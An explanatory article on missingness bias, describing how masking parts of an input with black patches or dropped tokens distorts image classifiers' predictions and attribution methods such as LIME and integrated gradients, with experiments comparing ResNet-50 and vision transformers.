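# Missingness bias in machine learning: how hidden or absent inputs push model predictions towards particular outputs

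## What it means to remove part of a model's input

Missingness bias is a systematic distortion of a machine-learning model's predictions, caused by whatever replaces a hidden part of the input, such as a black patch over part of a photograph or a placeholder for a word. Jain, Salman and colleagues named it in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a study of image classifiers. They took "missingness", meaning the absence of features from an input, from a 2020 article by Pascal Sturmfels, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, and added "bias" to describe the distortion that results from using coloured pixels to represent absence.

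### Why anyone hides inputs

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph, or "tumour" or "healthy" for a brain scan. It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, uses about 26 million learned numbers to compute its logits from the pixels, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why it classified a given photograph as "dog".

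So investigators experiment instead, by hiding part of the input and running the model again. Jain and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. An investigator can cover the owner and see how the probability of "dog" changes, then do the same with the dog's snout. Anything that can be hidden this way (a pixel, a patch, a word, a blood-pressure reading) is a feature, and a feature attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. The simplest attribution subtracts the model's output on the masked input from its output on the clean input. If the probability of "dog" is 0.90 on the clean input (the original photograph) and 0.50 on the masked input (the same photograph with a black patch over the owner), the owner gets a score of 0.40, and a reader would conclude that the classifier relies heavily on the owner to recognise the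 dog.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published explanation methods that remove parts of a model's input and measure how its output changes. Two of the best known are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions on many randomly masked copies of an input, and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The methods differ in how they remove features, which output they measure and how they summarize the results as a score, but they share the same reasoning, which Covert and colleagues trace to John Stuart Mill's method of difference. That method compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance except one, and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance.

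The masked photograph does not meet Mill's condition, because masking removed the owner but also added a black patch.

### Why most models cannot take a hole

Most models cannot take a picture with the owner left out and nothing put in the gap, because they are functions of a fixed list of inputs, and every input needs a value. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small grids of weights across the picture, multiplies each pixel under a grid by a weight and adds up the results, and no pixel value would mean "no pixel here".

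Black became a popular fill for removed parts of an image roughly because its value is zero, and zero times any weight adds nothing to the sum. Jain and colleagues point out that this reasoning holds only for a very simple model. Once the network also adds constants, or only part of the image is black, the choice of black is arbitrary. The border between the image and the black patch also causes trouble. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) placed a zero-filled square on a dog photograph and found unusually high activations in a ResNet-50 along the square's top edge, which means the network was responding to the mask itself. They suspect that the abrupt jump to zero activates the filters that respond to edges.

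An investigator who removes part of an input must put something in its place, called the fill value. For images, common choices are black, the dataset's average colour (usually a grey), a random colour, noise, or a blurred copy of the region. For text, a common choice is a placeholder token, and for a table of laboratory results, the column average. More elaborate methods draw the replacement from other examples or use a second model to generate something plausible. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) say in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Tübingen, that no choice is the correct one. Their example against grey is a classifier that detects grey boxes, because filling a hidden region with grey creates the object that the classifier looks for.

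Blurring has the opposite weakness of leaving too much information in the image. Covert and colleagues note that large smooth objects such as mountains remain visible, and Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell by eye what was in photographs after blurring the whole image.

Some models can run with part of their input missing. A transformer works on a set of tokens, which are patches of an image or pieces of words, and an investigator can remove some of them without putting anything in their place. XGBoost, a widely used program that uses decision trees to make predictions from tables, accepts empty cells. But the gaps can still affect these models' predictions. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report that on two medical tables, XGBoost's own handling of empty cells produced more bias than filling them with averages.

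The usual explanation for why a patch of uniform colour is so disruptive is that it takes the input outside the training distribution, the population of inputs from which the model's training examples came. A model's learned rules fit inputs from that population, and its behaviour on others can be arbitrarily bad. Ordinary photographs do not have black squares scattered over them, so a photograph that does is out-of-distribution, and the model has not learned to disregard the areas the squares cover. A model can learn to do this if it is trained on deliberately incomplete examples. Covert and colleagues point out that a model trained this way learns to recognise a zero as a missing value, whereas an ordinary model treats it as the feature's actual value.

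### Content, fill value and mask shape

Balasubramanian and Feizi distinguish three effects of masking. It removes the content under the mask, replaces it with a fill value, and introduces the shape of the mask. This shape is the outline and arrangement of the hidden regions, and it is visible whatever the fill value. In the photograph of the dog, masking the owner removes the person, adds a black area, and gives that area a person's silhouette.

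Missingness bias comes only from the fill value and the shape of the mask. Suppose that blacking out a person in an image makes the model assign a lower probability to "dog". If this happens because the person was part of the evidence for "dog", the investigator has found the dependence they were looking for, but if the black area or its outline caused the drop, the result is an artefact.

A formal condition from Covert and colleagues helps to show where the difficulty sits. Let x be the input, S the set of features that stay visible, and F(x, S) the model's output when only S is available. Removal is genuine, on their definition, if

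F(x, S) = F(x′, S) whenever x and x′ agree on every feature in S.

The content under a mask must not affect the model's output. Blurring fails this condition. Painting the region black meets it, because two photographs that differ only under the mask become identical once the mask is applied. However, the fill value and the shape of the mask can still affect the output. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore add a stricter demand, that the output should depend only on the visible part and not on the mask.

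What would the model output if the demand were met? One candidate is an average. Take every input that agrees with x on the visible features, weight each by how likely it is, and average the model's outputs over them; call the result A. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only way of removing features that agrees with the standard axioms of probability. With A in hand, the drop that an attribution method records falls into two parts:

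f(x) − f(masked x) = (f(x) − A) + (A − f(masked x))

Here f(x) − A is the drop in score caused by losing the content, and A − f(masked x) is the drop caused by the fill value and the mask shape. In the earlier example, the owner's score was 0.40. If photographs with the same dog and surroundings, but anything plausible where the owner stood, would average 0.85 for "dog" (this is A), then the owner accounts for 0.05 of that score and the black paint for the other 0.35. The attribution method would report 0.40 however the total was split between the two.

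Nobody can compute A exactly for real photographs, because that requires the probability of everything that might have been behind the patch. There is indirect evidence, though, that the artefact can be large. In their textbook, Mucsányi and colleagues discuss a comparison in which researchers erased pixels in the order of their attribution scores, tracked how fast accuracy fell, and compared this with erasing pixels in random order. If erasing pixels only removed information, random order should be the least damaging strategy on average. Yet once enough pixels were gone, random erasure did more damage than erasing by most of the attribution methods' scores. The textbook's explanation is that scattered holes form a pattern that adds information.

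### When absence is real evidence

Investigators created the blanks described so far. Real data also contain blanks, and these can be good evidence rather than a source of distortion, which is called informative absence. Consider a hospital record with no result for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Quite possibly nobody ordered the test because the doctor saw no sign of a heart attack. The blank then reflects a medical judgement about the patient, and a model that lowers its estimate of heart trouble because of it is using the record well.

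An investigator might erase the troponin result from the record of a patient who did have the test, to see how much the model relied on it. The blank looks the same as one left when no test was ordered, but it doesn't reflect a doctor's judgment. If the model has learned from real records that a blank goes with an unworried doctor, it will rate the erased record as low-risk, and the investigator will misjudge how much the troponin value mattered. Informative absence in the training data can therefore cause missingness bias when inputs are later erased.

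Statisticians call the process that leaves real data incomplete the missingness mechanism. When that process is unrelated to the values themselves, they call the data "missing completely at random". *Marformer* (2026), a paper on a transformer that predicts missing values, distinguishes this mechanism from the masking mechanism, by which a researcher hides further values in data that are already incomplete. In its approach, the prediction for a new case should also take into account how values went missing from that case.

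*Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (2025) uses the term "missingness bias" for a different problem, a bias in how the data came about. Hidden factors such as demographics influence both which kinds of data a hospital collected on a patient and what happened to that patient. In this report, the term always refers to the effect of how an absence is represented.

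*What is Missing?* (2026) studies neurons in image networks that become active when a particular concept is absent from the picture. If an animal is shaped like a horse and visibly has no stripes, that is evidence against "zebra", and a network can reasonably encode it. But the flank has to be in view. If a black rectangle covers it, the animal may or may not have stripes, and a network that responds to the rectangle as it would to a plain flank is showing missingness bias.

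### How to measure it

Researchers cannot obtain the ideal output A, so they compare a model's predictions on many clean inputs with its predictions on masked ones.

The simplest measure is the share of predictions that stay the same after masking. It is easy to interpret, but it mixes the bias with the effect of losing content, since hiding the whole dog in a photo of a dog should change the prediction. Jain and colleagues partly address this by hiding the least conspicuous patches first, most of which are background. If predictions change when only background is hidden, lost content is unlikely to explain the change.

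A prediction can change and still be reasonable. If half of a beagle is hidden, changing the answer from "beagle" to "terrier" is reasonable, but changing it to "crossword puzzle", which models have predicted for masked photographs, is not. Both teams therefore also use WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of meaning, to score how closely two class names are related. Jain and colleagues compare the new prediction with the old one, and Balasubramanian and Feizi compare it with the true label.

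Class entropy looks at the predictions in bulk. Run the classifier on a large set of masked inputs, let p(y) be the fraction that it assigns to class y, and compute

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

with the sum running over all classes. The unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. H is zero if every input lands in one class, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, if the predictions spread evenly over K classes. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which most of this research runs, the maximum is about 6.91. A low value on a set that is in truth evenly mixed indicates class skew, a shift of predictions towards a few classes.

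The newest of these measures compares the two sets of predictions directly. Sridhar and colleagues, whose method for correcting the bias is called MCal, define missingness bias as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write Q(y) for the fraction of masked inputs that the model assigns to class y, and P(y) for the fraction of clean inputs. Then

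D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln (Q(y) / P(y))

which is zero when the fractions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose a classifier assigns clean inputs equally to four classes, 25% each, and masking changes the shares to 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The entropy on the clean inputs is ln 4, or 1.386 nats. On the masked inputs, the large class contributes 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.250 and each of the three small classes contributes 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total of 0.940 nats. For the divergence of the masked distribution from the clean one, the large class contributes 0.7 × ln(0.70/0.25) = 0.721 and each small class contributes 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.25) = −0.092. The total is 0.446 nats, which equals the drop in entropy.

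That divergence is exactly the fall in entropy, 1.386 − 0.940. Whenever the clean predictions are evenly spread, the divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy on masked inputs. On a balanced set such as ImageNet, the two measures therefore carry the same information, which is probably why Sridhar and colleagues credit the divergence to the two earlier papers, although those papers report class entropy. On unbalanced data, the measures can differ. If a model's predictions are split 70/10/10/10 on clean inputs and 10/70/10/10 on masked ones, the entropy is 0.940 both times and doesn't reflect the change, while the divergence is 1.17. The divergence is clearly the better measure for medical data, where one diagnosis is often much more common than the rest.

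The divergence becomes infinite if the model assigns masked inputs to a class it never predicts for clean ones, such as "crossword puzzle" in a set of animal photographs, because P(y) is then zero. Adding a small constant to every count prevents this. Two other limits matter more for interpreting the published figures.

The divergence can miss changes in predictions when they cancel out. Suppose a model labels 50 of 100 brain scans "tumour" and 50 "healthy", and masking flips 20 predictions in each group. The totals are still 50 and 50, so the divergence is zero, although the prediction has changed for 40 of the 100 scans. The share of unchanged predictions, 60%, would reveal the problem, so it makes sense to report both measures. Neither measure detects a change in confidence that leaves the predicted class the same, such as a fall in the probability of "tumour" from 0.95 to 0.55, yet LIME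 and SHAP calculate their scores from such changes in probabilities or logits.

The divergence can also be high with no missingness bias at all. Suppose that 60% of scans are "healthy" and 40% are "tumour", that the model classifies every clean scan correctly, and that the mask now covers the whole scan. A rational guesser who knows these proportions but sees nothing will answer "healthy" every time, because that is the more likely class for each scan. The predicted frequencies go from 60/40 to 100/0, and the divergence is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. This is higher than in the four-class example, even though it comes entirely from lost content and not from the fill value or mask shape. A weaker form of the same effect should appear under partial masks, wherever one class is more common and little of the input remains.

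The lean towards the more common class comes from turning probabilities into a single predicted class. The guesser gives each hidden scan a 60% probability of being healthy and a 40% probability of showing a tumour, and the average of these probabilities matches the clean proportions exactly. Likewise, if the mask is chosen without regard to the input, the average of the ideal output A over all inputs equals the clean average. A divergence between average probabilities would therefore be zero for the guesser. Sridhar and colleagues count predicted classes, so their figures can include some of this lean, even though it doesn't reflect a flaw in the underlying probabilities.

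Balasubramanian and Feizi get around the problem without a new formula by applying the same mask to the same inputs with two different fill values. Both runs lose the same content and have the same mask shape, so any difference in their predictions must come from the fill.

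## Blacked-out patches that an image classifier takes for a crossword puzzle

Jain and colleagues named missingness bias in a study with one main experiment. They took every fifth photograph from ImageNet's validation set, 10,000 in all, and divided each into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, 16 pixels on a side. They removed more and more of the patches and recorded the predictions of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-S (a vision transformer of similar size, with 22 million learned parameters). They trained both on ImageNet with the same mild data augmentation (only random cropping and mirroring of the training pictures).

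They removed patches in three orders: at random, most salient first, and least salient first. They measured salience by how sensitive a standard ResNet-50's prediction is to each pixel. The most salient pixels tend to fall on the object in the foreground and the least salient on the background. They removed the same patches in the same order for both classifiers, so removing the least salient first should, if anything, have favoured the ResNet, because a ResNet's predictions depend little on those patches.

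The researchers removed patches from the ResNet's input by painting them black. ViT-S can run on an incomplete set of patches, so for that network they deleted the patches outright, which is called token dropping. Because the comparison changes both the network and the removal method, a further test is needed to separate their effects.

### What the two networks predicted

One photograph shows a flatworm, an ImageNet class, and both networks classified the intact image correctly. After Jain and colleagues removed patches, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the order of removal. ViT-S still predicted "flatworm" in two of the three cases. In the third it predicted "sea slug", a wrong but similar class.

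The ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle" when patches were blacked out in random order, which Jain and colleagues call "not totally unreasonable given the masking pattern". It had classified the mask, since black squares scattered over a regular grid look like a crossword and ImageNet has a class for crosswords.

When half the patches were removed at random, the ResNet's predictions across the whole set of photographs were also concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The set is balanced, so predictions should be spread almost evenly across classes, as those of ViT-S were. The entropy of the ResNet's predicted classes fell steeply as more patches were removed, regardless of the order.

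The ResNet's predictions for single photographs also changed quickly, even when the least salient patches were removed first. ViT-S mostly kept its original prediction after losing large parts of the picture. On the WordNet measure, the ResNet's new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones by the time a quarter of the image was gone (49 of 196 patches), while ViT-S still moved to related classes. The measure excludes photographs whose prediction stayed the same, which probably leaves the harder photographs for ViT-S and makes its good score more impressive.

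### Why a convolution has to process the fill

Each filter in the first layer of ResNet-50 covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it computes a weighted sum of 147 numbers. If the filter lies wholly on a black patch, the sum is a constant, which the network passes on like any other value. If the filter straddles the border of the patch, the sum includes both real and blacked-out pixels and is close to what a real dark edge would produce. The network does the same arithmetic in both cases and has no step that could exclude the blacked-out pixels.

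Later layers combine neighbouring results, so the disturbance spreads. By the last stage, the network has reduced the picture to a 7 by 7 grid, with each position lying over a square of four patches. If half the patches are removed at random, the chance that all four are visible is about 1 in 16, so only about 3 of the 49 positions lie over an intact piece of the photograph. Even those three take in information from well outside their own squares. The network then averages all 49 positions and computes its logits from the average.

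Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, showed how much depends on this processing. Instead of masking the picture, they set a random share of the numbers inside a ResNet-50 to zero, at different depths. Zeroing 25% of the numbers that enter the first of the network's four main stages cut its ImageNet accuracy to 0.14%. Zeroing 75% of the numbers just before the final averaging left accuracy at 73.57%. Zeros at that late point shrink all the averages by about the same factor, so the ranking of the classes hardly changes, whereas early zeros pass through every later filter. The late numbers may also be more redundant than the early ones, which makes the comparison imperfect. Still, the network loses so little accuracy without most of its late numbers that missing information does not explain why it fails when a quarter of the early ones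 are zeroed.

### How token dropping works

A vision transformer first turns a photograph into a set of tokens, which are lists of numbers. It cuts the picture into patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce a token. It then adds to each token a positional encoding, another list of numbers that depends only on the patch's position. The set also includes a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and which the model uses at the end to compute the logits.

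The attention layers then let the tokens exchange information. For each token i, an attention layer computes a score s(i, j) against every token j, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents v(j):

output(i) = Σⱼ w(i, j) v(j), where w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σₗ exp(s(i, l))

The weights add up to 1 for any number of tokens, so the formula works as well for 100 tokens as for 196. Token dropping relies on this. Jain and colleagues cut the clean photograph into patches, add each patch's position to its token, delete the tokens that lie under the mask, and run attention on the rest. They must add the positions before deleting anything so that a patch from the lower left corner keeps its location when its neighbours are gone. If a mask does not line up with the patches, they drop every token it touches, so the transformer loses slightly more of the picture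 than the ResNet does.

The same formula gives the effect of painting patches black in a transformer. Suppose the black squares coincide exactly with the patches. Every visible token then enters the first attention layer just as it would under token dropping, and the only difference is that black tokens are present as well. Let W be the total weight that a token gives to the black ones, and b the weighted average of their contents. Then

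output with black patches = (1 − W) × output with tokens dropped + W × b

With 98 black patches and 98 visible ones, and ignoring the class token, equal weights would give the black patches half the total weight (W = 0.5). If each black token got a tenth of the weight of a visible one, W would be 9.8/107.8, or about 0.09. So a transformer that has learned to give blank patches little weight, as it might from photographs with plain walls or clear skies, comes close to dropping those tokens. A convolution applies the same weights at every position regardless of content, and has no equally direct way of reducing a region's influence.

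### Other colours, shapes and networks

The resemblance to a crossword explains that one prediction, but the bias also occurs with other fill colours and without a regular grid. Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with the dataset's average colour, with one random colour per image, and with a random colour for every pixel, and the results closely matched those for black. They also removed 50 superpixels (irregular regions of similar neighbouring pixels) from images that had more than 130 of them, and the ResNet's predictions again got worse.

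Filling the hidden patches with a heavily blurred copy of the photograph left the ResNet with less bias than any single colour did, but did not remove the bias. It is hard to judge how much of this is an improvement, because blur leaves some of the content visible. If a blurred orange is still recognisable as an orange disc, an attribution method that fills patches with blur will give the fruit a low score even though the prediction depends on it.

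The bias appeared with patches of 14, 16, 28, 32 and 56 pixels, but it was weaker for the very large ones. One plausible reason is that larger patches create less border between black and visible areas. When a random half of the patches are black, these borders total about 2,900 pixels in a grid of 16-pixel patches and about 700 in a grid of 56-pixel patches. That would fit the unusually high activations that Balasubramanian and Feizi found along the edge of a zero-filled square. A second explanation could be true as well. Naseer and colleagues, who also saw the gap between transformers and convolutional networks narrow when they hid large blocks, suggest that such blocks often cover everything recognisable, so that the transformers fail too.

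The choice of ResNet-50 made little difference. Jain and colleagues obtained similar results with ResNet-18, with the older convolutional designs VGG-16 and InceptionV3, and even with a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. When they fine-tuned both main networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the ResNet again changed its predictions sooner than the transformer.

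Their most realistic test comes closest to the example of the dog and its owner. It uses MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have drawn a box around every object from 80 categories, and models must list the objects present. Jain and colleagues took the 21,634 validation images that contain people and removed the area inside each "person" box, except where it overlapped another object's box. They then compared each model's lists of the other objects before and after the removal, dividing the number of objects on both lists by the number on at least one. The transformer's lists stayed more consistent than the other network's. Some change would be legitimate, since a person is real evidence for a tie or a skateboard, and the two networks may rely on such context to different degrees. This makes the test less clean than the one with background patches, but it uses the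 kind of mask that an investigator would really draw.

### Training with half the patches missing

If the ResNet fails because black squares are unfamiliar, training on them should help. Jain and colleagues trained new copies of both networks on images with half the patches removed at random, painting them black for the ResNet and dropping the tokens for ViT-S. The retrained ResNet kept its predictions much better than the standard one, which suggests that although a convolution has to process the fill, it can learn to do so with less effect on the prediction.

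The retrained ViT-S behaved much like the original, which answers the objection that dropping tokens might itself distort predictions. A standard ViT-S is trained only on complete sets of 196 patches, so a photograph with 98 of them is also out-of-distribution. If the missing tokens distorted predictions, training on incomplete sets should have noticeably changed the network's behaviour, as training on images with black squares changed the ResNet's.

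Retraining produces a different network, and a feature that matters to it may not matter to the original model that someone wants to explain. It also takes a full training run, about 20 hours on four graphics processors for the ResNet-50 in this study. The main practical advantage of token dropping is that it needs no retraining.

### How much of the difference comes from token dropping

Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with blacked-out pixels and reported the result in an appendix. The transformer with black patches was already much less biased than the ResNet, as measured by class entropy, changed predictions and WordNet similarity. Dropping the tokens reduced the bias further. The main experiment compares a ResNet with black squares to a transformer with dropped tokens, so the gain it shows comes partly from the change of network rather than from token dropping alone. They plot the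 curves but don't say how much of the gain comes from each change.

Naseer and colleagues measured how much the effect depends on the network a year before the term "missingness bias" was in use. They were studying how well classifiers withstand occlusion, using a procedure called PatchDrop that sets the pixels of chosen patches to zero. The transformers they tested include the DeiT family, which has the same basic design as ViT-S but a different training recipe. With half of each photograph blacked out, DeiT-S classified 70% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. ResNet-50, which is about the same size, classified 0.1% correctly. Because the thousand classes are equally common, a program that always answered "crossword puzzle" would get the same score.

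The larger DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on clean images to 75.5% with half of each image removed, and was still 37% with nine tenths removed. DeiT-B classified three quarters of the images correctly from the visible halves, so those halves still held enough information to classify them. Lost content therefore cannot explain why another classifier drops to chance.

Naseer and colleagues found the same contrast inside the networks. They correlated each network's final features for a clean photograph with those for its masked version. With a quarter of the patches black, the correlation was 0.32 for ResNet-50 and between 0.80 and 0.92 for the four transformers they list. With three quarters black, it was 0.07 for ResNet-50 and between 0.31 and 0.56 for the transformers.

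A test in their appendix comes closer to isolating the effect of the black fill. They shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 frame, so that about two thirds of the input was black but no part of the scene was hidden. DeiT-S scored 62.9% and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%. Shrinking removes detail and changes the apparent size of the object, and a convolutional network may be more sensitive to those changes. But covered content can't explain ResNet-50's low score, and the black area is the most likely cause.

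Their own explanation is that attention adapts to the picture. In maps of DeiT-B's attention on masked photographs, the early layers attended to the whole area and the later layers attended mostly to the visible parts, so W in the formula above shrinks with depth.

The comparison between DeiT and ResNet-50 is partly unfair because DeiT was trained on images similar to the test images. Its training recipe uses extensive data augmentation, including random erasing, which overwrites random rectangles of the training photographs. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both networks the same mild augmentation. They still found a large gap, so the design of the network must account for some of it.

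A transformer's ability to ignore black squares also depends on where the squares fall. Naseer and colleagues shifted their masks slightly so that the squares no longer lined up with the transformers' patches. Most of the transformers still performed well, but ViT-L, the largest with over 300 million learned parameters, lost a significant amount of accuracy. Naseer and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its size or to the lack of DeiT's extensive augmentation. The shift may matter because a patch that is half photograph and half black becomes a single token, so attention cannot give the black half less weight without also giving the photograph less weight. A mask drawn around a person would also cut through patches, so a ViT that can handle aligned squares may still do poorly with it.

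Token dropping removes a patch without putting a fill value in its place, but the remaining tokens keep their positions, and a network could in principle infer the outline of the gap from those.

### What later vision models do with masked patches

ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and the vision transformer from 2020. Recent work bears on the finding without repeating the experiment exactly.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) provides the most useful evidence, from a test on ViT-B/16, a larger relative of ViT-S trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The test ranked each photograph's patches by a score that is high mainly for background, then masked patches in the input image itself rather than dropping tokens. Masking more than half the patches, starting with the highest scores, did not reduce accuracy and in one case raised it by 1.2%. Starting with the lowest scores, where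 the object tends to be, cut accuracy by up to 60% once 70% of the patches were masked. If the fill alone strongly distorted predictions, accuracy should have dropped in both conditions, since equal shares of the picture were masked. It dropped only when the object was covered, as expected if the network responds to content. The small gain could come from removing a misleading background, or from the mask's outline, which roughly traces the object when everything around it is covered.

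The gap between the two kinds of network persists in models trained on captioned pictures. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, a widely used model of that type. They were similarly accurate on unobstructed vehicles, but the transformers did substantially better when small obstructions were scattered over the image. The experiments suggest that training also affects how well a model handles obstructions, and the paper recommends training on masked images.

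Other recent results show that training matters even when the model's design is fixed. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers by starting with a shallow network and inserting layers as training proceeded. The finished network has the same design as one trained at full depth from the start. They used this method on masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing photographs from a fraction of their patches, and on DINOv3, which learns by matching the outputs of a second copy of itself. The grown autoencoders classified masked images better than conventional ones, both with random masks and with masks placed according to what the picture shows. For DINOv3, the benefit appeared with masks based on the picture's content. In *CODI* (2026), another training method's advantage over its competitors grew as random masks covered more of the image.

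All four papers measure accuracy, which also falls when a mask hides something important, and only the ViT-B/16 test includes a control for this. Together, the papers support the claim that a well-trained vision transformer suffers little from black or coloured patches on ordinary photographs, but not the broader claim that transformers are free of missingness bias. A transformer's training matters as well as its design. Convolutional networks that weren't trained on masked images remain a poor choice for any method that hides parts of the input.

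In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) use token dropping to find predictions that rely on the wrong part of a photograph. They delete the 196 tokens one at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for tokens outside the object's box by the average for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. Watermarks were one common cause of high ratios, and models with the same design but different training differed considerably in how much they relied on such cues.

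Kang and colleagues argue that a photograph with a token missing stays within the model's "natural input space". This is a reasonable assumption when one token out of 196 is missing. It is a much stronger assumption for methods that delete half the tokens at once, and the main evidence for it there is the retraining result for ViT-S.

Token dropping also works on models that answer questions about images, but it takes some extra work. *SpurLens* (2025) describes it for Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA 1.6. Qwen2-VL cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels but later merges them in groups of four, so the smallest piece that can be dropped is 28 by 28 pixels. The positional information for the dropped patches also has to be removed, and the text input needs the right number of placeholders for the remaining image tokens. All of this requires access to the model's code and weights, so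 an investigator who can only upload pictures to a commercial service still has to paint over pixels.

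## LIME explanations that scored no better than random ones

Jain and colleagues also tested how much missingness bias distorts feature attributions. They used LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016.

### How LIME computes its scores

LIME explains one prediction at a time. Jain and colleagues divided each photograph into 196 patches, as in their main experiment, and made 1,000 masked copies of it, each with a random selection of patches hidden. For ResNet-50 they painted the hidden patches in a single colour, and for ViT-S they dropped the tokens. They ran the classifier on every copy and recorded the logit of the class that it had predicted for the clean photograph. Then they fitted a linear formula to the 1,000 results:

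logit ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₉₆z₁₉₆

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden. They fitted the weights by ridge regression, which minimises the formula's squared errors plus a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty discourages large weights that only fit chance variation.

The weight wᵢ is the LIME score of patch i. If the patch over a dog's snout has a weight of 0.8, copies that show the snout have a "dog" logit about 0.8 higher, on average, than copies that hide it. The patches with the highest weights make up the explanation.

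### When the bias cancels out

A patch's weight reflects both the fill and the lost content, but some kinds of bias have little effect on the ranking. If each black patch lowers the logit by the same amount c, in addition to the effect of the lost content, the logit for a copy with n hidden patches falls by an extra nc. In the formula, this lowers the constant w₀ by 196c and raises every weight by c. The ridge penalty shrinks the increase slightly, by about the same proportion for every patch, so the order of the patches stays the same.

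Even this mild case can mislead someone who looks at the patches' scores and not just their order. If c is 0.3, a patch whose content counts slightly against "dog", with a true weight of −0.1, gets a score of 0.2 and looks like evidence for "dog".

The order of the patches changes if c differs between them. Painting a patch black changes the picture very little over dark fur, but over a bright sky it creates a dark object with sharp edges, so LIME will overestimate the sky's importance.

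The ranking of patches can also change if the effect depends on which patches LIME hides together. Suppose the logit drops by an extra d whenever two patches that share a side are both black, because together they form a larger dark shape. If LIME hides each patch half the time, each neighbour of a hidden patch is also black in half of the copies, so hiding a patch lowers the logit by an extra d/2 per neighbour on average. The weight of an interior patch, which has four neighbours, therefore rises by 2d, while that of a corner patch, which has two, rises by d. As a result, the corner patch can rank below an interior patch even though its content matters more to the model.

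Finally, the effect may depend on the whole pattern of black squares, as when the ResNet classified scattered squares as a crossword puzzle. The linear formula can't assign such an effect to individual patches, so it acts as noise. With 196 weights to estimate from 1,000 copies, the standard error of each weight is about 0.07 times the scatter the formula leaves unexplained. If that scatter is 3 logits, the error is about 0.2 per patch. If the whole content of the photograph contributes 10 logits, the average patch contributes only 0.05, so chance would determine much of the ranking.

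### Explanations with eight fill colours

Jain and colleagues tested whether the bias distorts the ranking by running LIME with eight fill colours. They used black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, magenta and cyan, which are the colours made by setting the red, green and blue values each to zero or the maximum. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the two sets of top-ranked patches by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. They averaged the result over 10,000 photographs.

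The ResNet's explanations were almost as inconsistent as random ones. Two random selections of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, which gives a score of about 0.05. A user who explained the same ResNet prediction once with a black fill and once with a white one could get largely different accounts of what the network relied on.

The top patches differed between colours, so this network's bias is not the harmless kind that shifts every weight equally. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, which could be measured by running LIME twice with the same colour but fresh maskings. Red and cyan are also extreme colours, and black and grey might agree better.

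ViT-S with dropped tokens gave the same explanation for every colour, but only because the calculation doesn't use colour. This consistency is convenient for users, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are correct.

### The same dependence in integrated gradients

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, had already described this problem for integrated gradients, a method that does not hide patches at all. It compares the photograph with a reference image that stands for the absence of everything, often plain black. The method fades from the reference to the photograph in small steps and measures, at each step, how fast the output for the class changes with each pixel. The score of pixel i is

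φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the photograph, x′ is the reference image, f is the model's output and α runs from 0 (all reference) to 1 (all photograph). The scores of all the pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), so they divide the total rise in output among the pixels.

If a pixel already has the colour of the reference, the first factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero, and so is the pixel's score, however much the network relies on it. With a black reference, the black parts of a killer whale score zero for the prediction "killer whale". Sturmfels and colleagues also give a medical example, in which a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal and a good model would rate such a patient as high risk. With a reference of all zeros, though, integrated gradients would give blood sugar no importance for that prediction.

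All the pixels fade in together here, so there is no mask with an outline, and the dependence on the reference must come from the fill value alone.

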